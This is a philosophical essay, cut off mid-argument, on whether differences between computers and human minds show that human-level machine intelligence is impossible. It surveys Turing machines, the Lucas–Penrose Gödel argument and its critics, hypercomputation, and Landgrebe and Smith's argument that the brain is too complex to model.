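# Why a Computer's Differences from the Human Mind Do Not Show That It Cannot Reach Human-Level Intelligence

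## What the argument says and what it leaves out

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether a computer could match the human mind. Many who say it could not use an argument from difference, which starts from a claimed difference between minds and computers and concludes that no computer can reach human-level intelligence. They say, for example, that minds understand what they say, grow out of living tissue or grasp mathematical truths by insight, while computers manipulate symbols according to rules. Human-level intelligence here means performance within the human range across the tasks that require thought.

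The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) maintains that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a person, is impossible, not just distant or difficult. This claim covers machines nobody has designed yet, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the machines now in use. Its defenders have to show something about computers in general, and the standard way to describe computers in general is as Turing machines.

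### Turing machines and real computers

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described the device now called a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite set. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

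The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a table that adds two whole numbers. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so 111 means 2 and 11 means 1, and a single 0 separates the two numbers. With the states renamed A to D, the table has six rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to B |
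| B | write 1, move right, go to C | keep 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | keep 0, move right, go to D | keep 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 2 and 1, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1 of 111011. It erases that 1, moves right to the gap between the numbers, and fills the gap with a 1. Then it moves back to the left end and erases another 1. After ten steps the tape holds 1111, which stands for 3.

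A table like this does one job. Turing also designed a universal machine that can carry out the table of any other Turing machine. To do this, he turned the rules into text. State number 3, for instance, becomes a D followed by three A's, and symbol number 1 becomes a D followed by one C. The universal machine's tape holds the coded table of the machine it imitates, followed by a coded record of that machine's current situation (what is on its tape, where its head is, and which state it is in). The universal machine searches the table for the rule that fits the situation, writes out the resulting situation, and starts again. It does all of this by finding, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters. A laptop that runs whatever program its owner installs works on the same plan.

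Other definitions of calculation, such as the American logician Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, pick out exactly the same class of solvable problems. A device is Turing-equivalent if, given enough memory and time, it can compute exactly what Turing machines can compute. The equivalence concerns which problems a device can solve. It leaves open how the device solves them, how fast, and out of what material. (The Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by a definite step-by-step method, is a further claim and does not by itself settle anything about minds.)

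Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued that a similarity people made much of, that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity, does not matter in theory. His reason was that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, including Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer that would have run on wheels and cards. The same reasoning implies that a difference in material between two computers does not matter in theory either. Whether it also applies to a difference in material between a computer and a brain is part of what the two sides dispute.

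Nobody can build an unlimited tape, and Turing noted that most actual computers have "only a finite store". The Manchester computer of his day could be in about 2^165,000 different states, and a modern phone can be in vastly more, but still finitely many. In principle, then, a finite table could list what the machine does next from each state and each input, and a Turing machine could follow that table. So a Turing machine can do whatever a real computer does with its inputs. But a real computer cannot compute everything a Turing machine can, because some functions would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

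This makes the Turing machine the right target for a sceptic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a proof that no Turing machine can compute some function is also a proof that no computer we could ever build will compute it. The failure of a particular program does not show that every computer must fail.

### Differing, lacking and failing

A person who doubts machine intelligence may mean that a computer works differently from a mind, that it lacks something a mind has, or that it cannot perform at human level. These are separate claims, but writers often treat them as one.

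*Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a paper on using AI to make heritage guidance easier to read, reports that many experts think AGI is impossible because machines at best simulate cognition and lack such things as contextual awareness, emotional understanding and subjective experience. Yet the same paper describes AGI as matching or exceeding human capabilities across a wide range of tasks. On that description, a list of missing features does not show that AGI is impossible unless someone also shows that no machine could do the tasks without them. The paper is summarising other people's views, and some of those people probably use "intelligence" to mean an inner nature rather than a capacity to do things. They may be right about the inner nature, but that does not establish what tasks a machine could do.

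In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) distinguishes between *computable* and *computed*. Human thought is computable if some program could produce the same results, and computed if the brain produces them by running a program. Thought may be computable even if it is not computed. Showing that the brain is not a computer therefore establishes a difference between the two, but does not settle whether a computer could match human performance.

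The word "thinking" is also ambiguous. Asking whether a machine thinks can mean asking whether it does the things for which people need intelligence, or whether it has a mind, perhaps a conscious one. Turing set the second question aside and proposed a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. He foresaw the objection that a machine might think, but very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but it counts against the test rather than the machine, because a machine that thought in its own way might fail to pass for human. Turing replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass.

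*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) makes the same argument in a current dispute over whether AI can do the interpretive analysis that social scientists do. Some critics hold that interpretation requires a mind. The paper argues that researchers can test whether a system performs the analysis without deciding whether it thinks.

Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, treats it as one. The survey asked participants how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. One of the considerations in favour was that intelligence beyond a certain level is enough for consciousness by default. But if human-level intelligence always brings consciousness, anyone who is sure that computers cannot be conscious has a reason to deny that they can reach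 human level. That argument depends on the link between intelligence and consciousness, which its defenders would have to establish.

### The argument in numbered steps

In its plain form, the argument from difference runs:

1. Human minds have a certain feature, F.
2. Computers do not have F.
3. Therefore no computer can reach human-level intelligence.

As it stands, this argument is invalid, because both premises could be true and the conclusion false. For example, a person multiplying 47 by 86 on paper might use the tables she learned at school to work out 47 times 80 as 3,760 and 47 times 6 as 282, then add them to get 4,042. A pocket calculator that works in binary could use doubling instead, since doubling a binary number only means putting a zero on the end. Because 86 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 2, the calculator doubles 47 once, twice, four times and six times, which gives 94, 188, 752 and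 3,008, and adds these to get 4,042 as well.

A person multiplying 47 by 86 remembers her times tables and understands what multiplication is, while a calculator does neither. If the argument from difference were valid, these differences would show that a calculator cannot multiply the two numbers, but it can.

A program may be able to hide even a visible difference in performance, since a machine in the imitation game can be slow and wrong on purpose. In Turing's sample conversation, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721.

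The calculator refutes the form of the argument and nothing more. Multiplication was already a matter of fixed rules when people did it by hand, and Turing modelled his machine on people doing exactly that kind of work. A sceptic can fairly answer that conversation or scientific judgement is another matter. To make good on that answer, though, the sceptic has to add something, and the argument then looks like this:

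1. No Turing-equivalent device can have F.
2. Nothing that lacks F can perform at human level.
3. Therefore no computer can reach human-level intelligence.

This version is valid, and it no longer includes the claim that human minds have F. That claim makes the second premise tempting, since people have F and do perform at human level, but the conclusion follows without it. The argument does need the bridging premise, which a bare statement of difference does not contain. To supply that premise, a sceptic has to establish three things.

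The difference must hold for every Turing-equivalent device, whatever program it runs. Turing said his question was about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. Because digital computers are universal, he could reduce it to whether one particular machine could play the imitation game well, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program. Anyone who answers no is making a claim about all possible programs. Rapaport gives an example of how an argument can easily cover only some of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on tacit know-how that computational methods could not capture, but he had in mind the explicit logical rules of the AI of his time. Rapaport grants that Dreyfus may have been right about those. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, have since modelled a good deal of tacit know-how, and they too are programs that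 a Turing machine can run.

The missing feature must also be necessary for human-level performance. Many things happen in a person at work that don't contribute to the result. Some people move their lips when they multiply, for example, but a calculator can multiply without lips. When someone names a feature of the mind that no computer could have, Rapaport advises first asking whether that feature is essential to cognition or only part of how human bodies happen to produce cognition.

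Finally, there must be no other feature that can serve the same purpose. The woman with the pencil needed her times tables, at least for the method she used, but the calculator has adding circuits instead. Rapaport makes the same point about a harder case. The philosopher Aaron Sloman doubts that digital computers can replicate the spatial insight that ancient mathematicians used to make their discoveries. Rapaport answers that computers do not have to replicate it, as long as they can reach the same results by other means. That would be enough, but the reply does not show that other means exist for every such discovery.

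Ruling out every substitute is hard, since the substitutes include mechanisms nobody has thought of. Mathematicians sometimes prove something this general. Turing's 1936 work led to a proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof works by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction, so it covers unknown methods as well as known ones.

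### "Nobody knows how" and "it is impossible"

Many arguments offer something weaker. Rapaport sets out one of them, from the computer scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in four steps. A computer would have to solve certain very difficult problems to pass for a person in conversation. Certain mathematical and computational methods are now known for tackling such problems. None of these methods can solve them. Therefore the problems cannot be solved. Rapaport grants the premises for the sake of argument but rejects the inference from "is not" to "cannot". It would be valid only with the extra premise that there can be no other methods, and he sees no reason to believe that. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets.

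Rapaport records that Smith answered by comparing people who put their hopes in new methods to defenders of perpetual motion machines. But physicists reject perpetual motion because the laws of thermodynamics rule it out, not because nobody has managed it yet. The comparison needs a similar independent argument against machine intelligence, and Rapaport says that whether there is one is what is in dispute.

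"Impossible" can also mean impossible in practice. Chess has a perfect strategy, and a simple program could in principle find it by working through every line of play, but this would take more space and time than the universe has. So a task can be computable even though no computer will ever carry it out. A sceptic could argue that human-level intelligence is such a task, but would have to show that no shortcut can get a machine into the human range. That would be difficult, because human players are far from perfect, and programs already play superb chess using methods that are good enough without being perfect.

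The absence of a known method is still some evidence. It can support a forecast that machines will not reach human level soon, and a long run of failed attempts would support it better. But a single invention could prove such a forecast wrong, which is not true of a proof of impossibility. Rapaport borrows from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden the remark that proving something false differs greatly from failing to prove it true. Likewise, a sceptic's failure to prove that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence does not prove that they can.

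Two faults of reasoning, begging the question and arguing from incredulity, can hide the gap in the argument. Begging the question means using a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Arguing from incredulity means treating one's inability to imagine how something could be true as evidence that it is false. Rapaport calls such reasoning "merely autobiographical".

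Those who think human-level machines are impossible have tried in several ways to show that the differences between minds and computers rule them out. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that minds do what no Turing machine can compute. They rely on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by an argument meant to avoid both Gödel's theorem and the disputed assumption that human reasoning is fundamentally consistent. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a living brain is too complex for anyone to model well enough. Dreyfus and others hold that brains and computers work too differently for a computer to match human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle argues that a machine running a program could only simulate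 understanding. Critics reply that a difference alone does not show that human-level machines are impossible, and some also argue that a computer could in principle reproduce everything a person does.

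## The view that minds do what no Turing machine can compute

Lucas and Penrose do more than most sceptics to fill the gap in the argument from difference. A sceptic has to show that every Turing-equivalent device lacks some feature, whatever program it runs. Lucas and Penrose rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which applies to every such device. The theorem does not settle whether people have the feature that machines lack, or whether human-level performance requires it.

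### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a precise language together with axioms and rules of inference, all definite enough for a machine to check whether a proof follows them. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and that sentence's negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic leaves some sentence of its own language undecided, so that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation. (For half of this result Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.)

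Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and F can express "the number m codes a proof in F of formula number n" as a statement of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G, called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G in F. Suppose F proved G. Some number would code that proof, and F could prove this by calculation. F would then both prove and refute G, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

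F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute about minds depends on it.

To apply this to computers, consider a machine that prints sentences of arithmetic one after another. There is a formal system whose theorems are exactly those sentences and whatever follows from them by logic. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that Gödel's theorem could not be applied to Turing machines without this fact. This fact also holds for neural networks, not just for programs that reason in explicit steps, though the system's axioms and rules may be extremely complicated.

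### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the theorem that minds are essentially different from machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and of types of operation.
2. Somebody could therefore write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the resulting formal system.
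3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person standing outside the system can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind. Since the reasoning applies to any machine, no machine is.

Lucas thought that adding a random element would not help. A machine might choose at random which theorem to prove next, but one that chose at random to "prove" falsehoods would not look much like a mind.

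Lucas could have used a result of Turing's, which is much easier to prove than Gödel's theorem and applies directly to Turing machines. Lucas (2003) later explained in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Gödel's theorem gave him "something more". His argument needs a limit that applies to machines but not to people, and anyone who follows Gödel's proof seems to learn a truth that the machine cannot prove.

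Lucas granted that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to outdo people at it. He denied only that a single machine could simulate all such behaviour. These claims are consistent, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. He also allowed that someone might one day build a system of valves and relays so complicated that it got the Gödel question right. He thought its builder would then have created a mind, and that the system would no longer count as a machine.

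Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose (1996), a reply to nine critics of the second book, recalled that he had been close to believing in machine minds until he sat in on logic lectures at Cambridge in 1952–53. He concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. An algorithm is sound if every statement it produces is true, and knowably sound if people can recognise that it is sound.

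Perhaps mathematicians run a sound algorithm that nobody can recognise as sound. Penrose admitted that this is logically possible but thought it far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, and answering those questions never helped our remote ancestors survive. He argued that natural selection could more plausibly have favoured a general ability to understand. That seems right, but a general ability could be computational too, and Penrose needs the Gödel argument itself to rule that out. He also considered mathematical robots that engineers produce by training or simulated evolution. The finished program might be unfathomable, he said, but the engineers would know the procedure that produced it and could use that procedure to construct the formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies.

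If human thought is not computable, the physics of the brain is not computable either, and Penrose accepted this consequence. In quantum theory, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. Penrose proposed that superpositions are unstable and that a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity will explain how they collapse to a single state. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this collapse occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The collapse would be the uncomputable step, and it could change the strength of connections among thousands of neurons at once.

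Penrose described his reasons for expecting the future theory to be uncomputable as "far from conclusive". He also acknowledged the difficulty of maintaining delicate quantum states in microtubules and the greater difficulty of extending them from one nerve cell to the next. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that such states break down too quickly to matter to how the brain works. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, rightly replies that this does not completely rule out quantum effects in the brain. But the microtubule hypothesis only describes how a brain might do something uncomputable. Penrose relies mainly on Gödel for evidence that brains actually do so.

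### Does anyone know that the machine is consistent?

Lucas's fourth step is the weak one. A reader of Gödel's proof learns that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the reader must also know that F is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not establish.

Chalmers asks what we should expect if some sound formal system F captured human reasoning. F could prove "if F is consistent, then G", where G is F's Gödel sentence, but it could prove neither G nor its own consistency. People could then follow Gödel's proof and apply it to any system they liked, but they could not prove that the system capturing their own reasoning was consistent. As far as anyone can tell, people are in that position. Mathematicians' understanding of Gödel's theorem is therefore no evidence that they are not machines.

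People are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent because its axioms look plainly true. A program that matched a whole human mind would not consist of axioms like these. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, Maudlin (1995) imagines a computer simulating every particle in Penrose's brain. A second program detects when the simulated Penrose announces that he is unassailably convinced that some Turing machine will never halt, and then prints "does not halt". This system produces mathematical claims mechanically, so Gödel's theorem should apply to it. But the real Penrose could not read the program in his lifetime, let alone work out whether its claims are consistent. Its rules describe how particles move, so they include no rules of inference that a logician could inspect.

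Penrose might reason that the program is sound because it matches his brain and his own methods are sound. But he would be relying on outside evidence, such as brain scans. Chalmers observes that F could use outside evidence in the same way without contradiction, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove from its own resources.

Lucas replied to the worry about consistency that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of a system's consistency inside that system, and that a person can step outside it and argue informally. He added that people can, in a sense, decide to be consistent by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction they find. These points help explain why people trust their own reasoning, but they don't show that minds can do what no machine can. Resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy.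 It could also examine its record and conclude that it is probably consistent.

Penrose answered that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules. They reduce a proof to steps that anyone can see are correct, so he thought the axioms and rules behind their reasoning ought to be recognisable too. This is true of published proofs, but it is much less clear that it is true of the mental processes that find proofs and recognise them as good, which a machine would have to match. Chalmers notes that for a neural network, the corresponding "rules of inference" might be about as complex as the network itself. A person could rely on such a process, and it could be reliable, even if nobody could analyse it.

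Penrose had another argument, which he regarded as the central one and which most of his critics overlooked. A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of proof available to people. She trusts those methods, so on this supposition F is sound, and she does not have to examine F to reach that conclusion. F′, the system F with "I am F" added as a further assumption, is then sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. She has worked this out using only F's methods and the supposition, which are all that F′ contains. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so she is not F.

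Chalmers saw no obvious flaw in this, but he came to think that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that a contradiction arises even if nobody assumes that the mathematician is a formal system. Take any reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences, and knows what she believes. Suppose she is also certain that she believes no contradictions. By Gödel's method one can construct a sentence K that is equivalent to "she does not believe K". Then:

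1. If she believed K, she would believe that she does not believe it. She would also be aware of believing it, so she would believe a contradiction.
2. She can work this out herself. Being certain that she believes no contradictions, she concludes that she does not believe K.
3. But that conclusion is equivalent to K, so she now believes K.
4. By the first step, she believes a contradiction.

Chalmers concludes that we should give up the assumption that we know with certainty that we are sound, though we may still be sound.

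Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust herself without contradiction if she restricts what she asserts. Suppose she asserts only sentences of the form "this Turing machine never halts", and is always right about them. She may privately believe that she is sound, but she never asserts it because it is not a sentence of that form, so the contradiction does not arise. The reply shows that a being beyond computation, like the reasoner he describes, could trust itself without contradiction, but not that human mathematicians have the certainty his argument requires. Someone who thinks that people are computable can give up that certainty instead, and nothing in Gödel's theorem counts against doing so.

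McCullough, quoted in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma 2006), concludes that the limit lies in our ability to reason about our own reasoning, and does not put computers at a disadvantage to people. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence," which everyone except Penrose can believe without error. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerns the methods all mathematicians share and not his personal beliefs. He was right that these sentences do not reproduce his argument, but they make it harder to assume, as Lucas did, that a conscious mind has no weakness of this kind.

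### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people are not obviously consistent. Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection in 1950, before either Lucas or Penrose had written on it. His short answer was that mathematicians had proved that machines have limits, but people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. He had made the point more sharply in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible.

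A program could examine a formal system for an hour, looking for contradictions, and if it found none, accept both the system and its Gödel sentence. It would sometimes be wrong, but it would also accept many truths that a more cautious program could never prove. Mathematicians do something similar when they trust a set of axioms because no one has found a contradiction in them for a century.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that in standard logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, but sane people are not willing to say just anything. He compared people's contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, and said that people withdraw a contradiction when they discover it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people follow a plainly inconsistent set of rules and accept all the consequences.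 But a program can also hold conflicting beliefs for a while without deriving everything from them, and drop one when it detects the conflict.

Lucas foresaw this and maintained that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, since it would follow definite rules for correcting itself. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, proved a theorem that supports him. It concerns a machine that may assert a sentence and later retract it, and it covers only the sentences that the machine asserts at some point and never afterwards retracts. There may be no Turing machine that can list these sentences, so Gödel's original theorem need not apply to them. Savelyev showed that if they include Peano arithmetic and satisfy a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, there is still a true sentence that does not follow from them. So a machine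 does not escape incompleteness in the long run merely by making mistakes and correcting them.

Savelyev thinks that human knowledge converges on truth and that Turing's escape is therefore untenable, but he does not conclude that minds are uncomputable. If everything humanity would eventually settle on in arithmetic is consistent in the required sense, his theorem implies that either some processes in the human brain are uncomputable or there are truths of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. Gödel had reached a similar conclusion. He doubted that any problem lies permanently beyond human reason, but his theorem does not support that conviction. Lucas and Penrose tried to establish the first possibility without relying on it.

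Penrose agreed that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but he argued that they can correct them by reference to an ideal standard of proof. He also argued that doubting this standard would mean doubting all of science. The second claim seems too strong. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem went unchallenged for eleven years, and Gottlob Frege's attempt to put arithmetic on a firm foundation turned out to be inconsistent, yet physics and engineering carried on undisturbed. Science needs reliable mathematics, but that doesn't require mathematicians to be consistent in every conceivable case.

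Penrose raised the possibility that actual mathematicians are computational although the ideal they strive for is not. He granted that this may seem reasonable, but objected that it leaves unexplained how they manage to approach the ideal. That is a fair question, though approximating something uncomputable is not mysterious in itself. For example, a program can correctly decide whether many programs halt, even though no program can do so for all of them. A computer only has to match actual mathematicians to reach human-level performance in mathematics, so if they could be computational, the argument does not show that a computer cannot reach it.

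### Another machine can prove it

For any F, a stronger system can prove F's Gödel sentence, G. The simplest way to build one is to add G to F as a new axiom. The stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, which a third system can prove, and so on. Turing therefore called the human success a "petty triumph" over one machine, and said there was no question of triumphing over all machines at once.

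Lucas thought this missed the point. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first produces a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may revise the machine, and Lucas may attack the revised version. Lucas argued that the mechanist can't answer him by pointing to another machine that proves the sentence, because the mechanist has to say which machine the mind is and stick to it. He also argued that the mechanist can't escape by building in the Gödel procedure, so that the machine keeps adding Gödel sentences to its own axioms. Even infinitely many additions have to come from some finite rule, and in his view a mind can take that rule into account and find a truth that the enlarged system cannot prove.

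Lucas is right that every machine in the series can be outdone. But to outdo each one himself, he has to recognise that each new system is consistent, and the systems become harder to understand as the series continues. Eventually one will be too complicated for him. His assumption that a mind "can always go one better" is close to what he set out to prove. Constructing a Gödel sentence is also a mechanical procedure, so a program given a description of another system can write out that system's Gödel sentence as readily as Lucas can. Anyone outside a system who has good reason to trust it has the same advantage over it, and a machine can be in that position. Savelyev makes a related objection to Penrose. Each step in getting from a system to its Gödel sentence is computable, so it is hard to see how taking those steps could reveal an ability that is not computable. He infers that Penrose's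 reasoning must contain an error, but does not claim to locate it.

### Two attempts without Gödel's theorem

Savelyev had made a more ambitious argument in 2018, in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*. The paper describes a man alone in a room with a computer. An experimenter believes that a certain Turing machine computes all his answers, and she has installed a simulation of it on his computer. She asks him for a whole number, and he runs the simulation to see what she expects him to say. If it produces a number x, he answers x + 2. If it has produced nothing after a reasonable wait, he answers 8. The experimenter secretly controls the computer's speed. If the simulation would ever finish, she can repeat the experiment with a computer fast enough to finish it before he answers. His answer then differs from the machine's, so the machine does not compute all his answers.

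The theorem assumes that the simulation can access all the information the man has, and that at least one human being could behave as he does. In its original form, it does not assume that people are consistent. Savelyev stated that the result "does not indicate any innate superiority of human beings to Turing machines". He added that nothing in it contradicts the hypothesis that, for any experimenter and any limited time, some machine could pass for human. So even if the proof works, it establishes a difference between people and machines but gives no reason to think machines would perform worse.

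There is reason to doubt that it works. If the man were replaced with a robot programmed to follow the same instructions, the experimenter could make the robot contradict her prediction in the same way, even though the robot is itself a computer. Speeding up the computer changes the situation in which the robot answers, so a prediction that leaves out the speed will fail for both robots and people. A later version of the paper includes the computer's speed in the calculation, but it reaches the weaker conclusion that either human beings do something uncomputable or their reasoning is fundamentally unsound. Savelyev rejects the second alternative, but in doing so he brings back the assumption about human consistency that he had hoped to avoid.

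Muraleedharan offers a different proof. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but it could never establish this by inspecting the tape, because the inspection would never end. The mathematician who defined the machine knows that the tape is unlimited from the definition. A program given the definition could draw the same conclusion, so the proof compares a person who has the relevant information with a machine that doesn't.

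### What one unprovable truth would show

Suppose that Lucas was right, and that for every machine there is a truth that the machine cannot prove and a person can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that strong artificial intelligence, the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as humans, would then be false. That follows if "the same" means every ability. But it would not rule out a machine that performs within the human range, since most people count as intelligent without ever having proved a Gödel sentence.

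The Gödel sentence for a machine as complicated as a brain would have to encode a description of the whole machine, which might take longer than a lifetime to read. Lucas conceded that the question that defeats the machine is "rather niggling, even trivial", but it was enough for his purpose because he wanted to show only that minds and machines are not the same. Someone who wants to show that machines cannot do science or hold a conversation needs a further premise connecting the Gödel sentence to those tasks, and Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

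Penrose did want the stronger conclusion. He believed that mathematical insight is one instance of a general power of understanding, that this power is uncomputable, and that a computer without it would "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. Maudlin objects that a brain could work in an uncomputable way and still give answers that a computer could give. He imagines a super-mathematician who finds out whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all the infinitely many numbers one by one. No Turing machine can do that, but one can reach the same answer by another route. The answer is yes, as the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. Maudlin also argues that, however brains work, a person's behaviour is finite and therefore always computable in principle.

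In reply, Penrose pointed out that nobody could store prepared answers to every possible series of questions, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. This is a strong objection to a machine that looks up stored answers, but it does not apply to one that works out its answers as it goes along. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk so fluently and intelligently. Chatbots now do so routinely. This counts against his doubt, but it does not refute his claim that human understanding is uncomputable, or his view that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a machine that lacks understanding.

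### Machines beyond Turing's

Someone who doubts the Gödel argument can still think that the brain does something no Turing machine can. In 1939 Turing described a machine with an added component, an "oracle", that answers in one step questions no Turing machine can settle, such as whether a given program will ever halt. He did not suggest how to build one. Computing of this kind was later called hypercomputation.

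The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that many writers rule out this view because they misread the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is only about step-by-step methods, but they cite it as if it meant that a Turing machine can imitate any mechanism. It leaves open what a physical system, including a brain, might do in some other way. In Copeland's view, nothing now known rules out a brain that computes more than a Turing machine can, so the mind could be entirely mechanical and still exceed Turing's limits. This seems logically correct, and anyone who claims to know that the brain is computable should take it seriously, but it is not evidence that the brain exceeds those limits. As Savelyev notes, nobody knows whether nature contains any process that is uncomputable in every sufficiently accurate physical model.

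The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord goes further and argues that human minds are hypercomputers. One of his arguments, published with colleagues in 2006, uses the busy beaver problem, which is to find the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can leave on an initially blank tape before halting. People had found the answers for n from 1 to 4, and Bringsjord and his colleagues argued that if people can find the answer for one value of n, they can eventually find it for the next. It would follow that people can solve the problem for every n, which no Turing machine can do. But a few known answers are no evidence of an unlimited ability, since a trivial program could print them. The argument therefore depends on the step from each value to the next. Anyone who thinks human minds are computable would reject that step, and it is very doubtful because each added state can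 bring in machines whose behaviour no known method can settle.

Hypercomputation is also hard to reconcile with the Gödel argument. Penrose recognised that if his reasoning works against Turing machines, it also works against machines with oracles, and against machines with still more powerful oracles. He concluded that the physics of the brain must go beyond all of them. But if the argument applies to every definite proposal about how minds work, one could equally suspect that it reveals a general difficulty about self-knowledge rather than a special weakness of computers.

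In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) considers a different limit, asking whether anyone could scan a particular brain without destroying it, then copy it and predict what it will do. Quantum mechanics might prevent this, because no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and tiny quantum details might influence what a brain does. Aaronson regards the question as unsolved because he can imagine worlds where such copying is possible and others where it is not, all consistent with known physics. He takes seriously the possibility that an outside observer could not even assign reliable probabilities to people's choices.

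If that turned out to be true, each human mind might be impossible to copy, unlike an ordinary computer program. But Aaronson distinguishes simulating one person's brain from making something brain-like that could pass the Turing test, and his position doesn't rule out a computer passing the test. A machine might never be able to predict what a particular woman will say next, but her friends can't either, and they still hold conversations with her.

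## The view that a living brain is too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to model a complex system such as the brain. They are materialists who accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and unlike Penrose, they do not claim that it does something uncomputable. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they grant that a computer could run a model of a complex system if somebody had one. If they are right, human-level machines are out of reach because people cannot build the necessary model, whether or not minds go beyond Turing machines.

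In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith first argued that a living brain is too complex to model. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

### The argument premise by premise

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the first edition, lays out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
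2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. That takes a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. For mathematical reasons, nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

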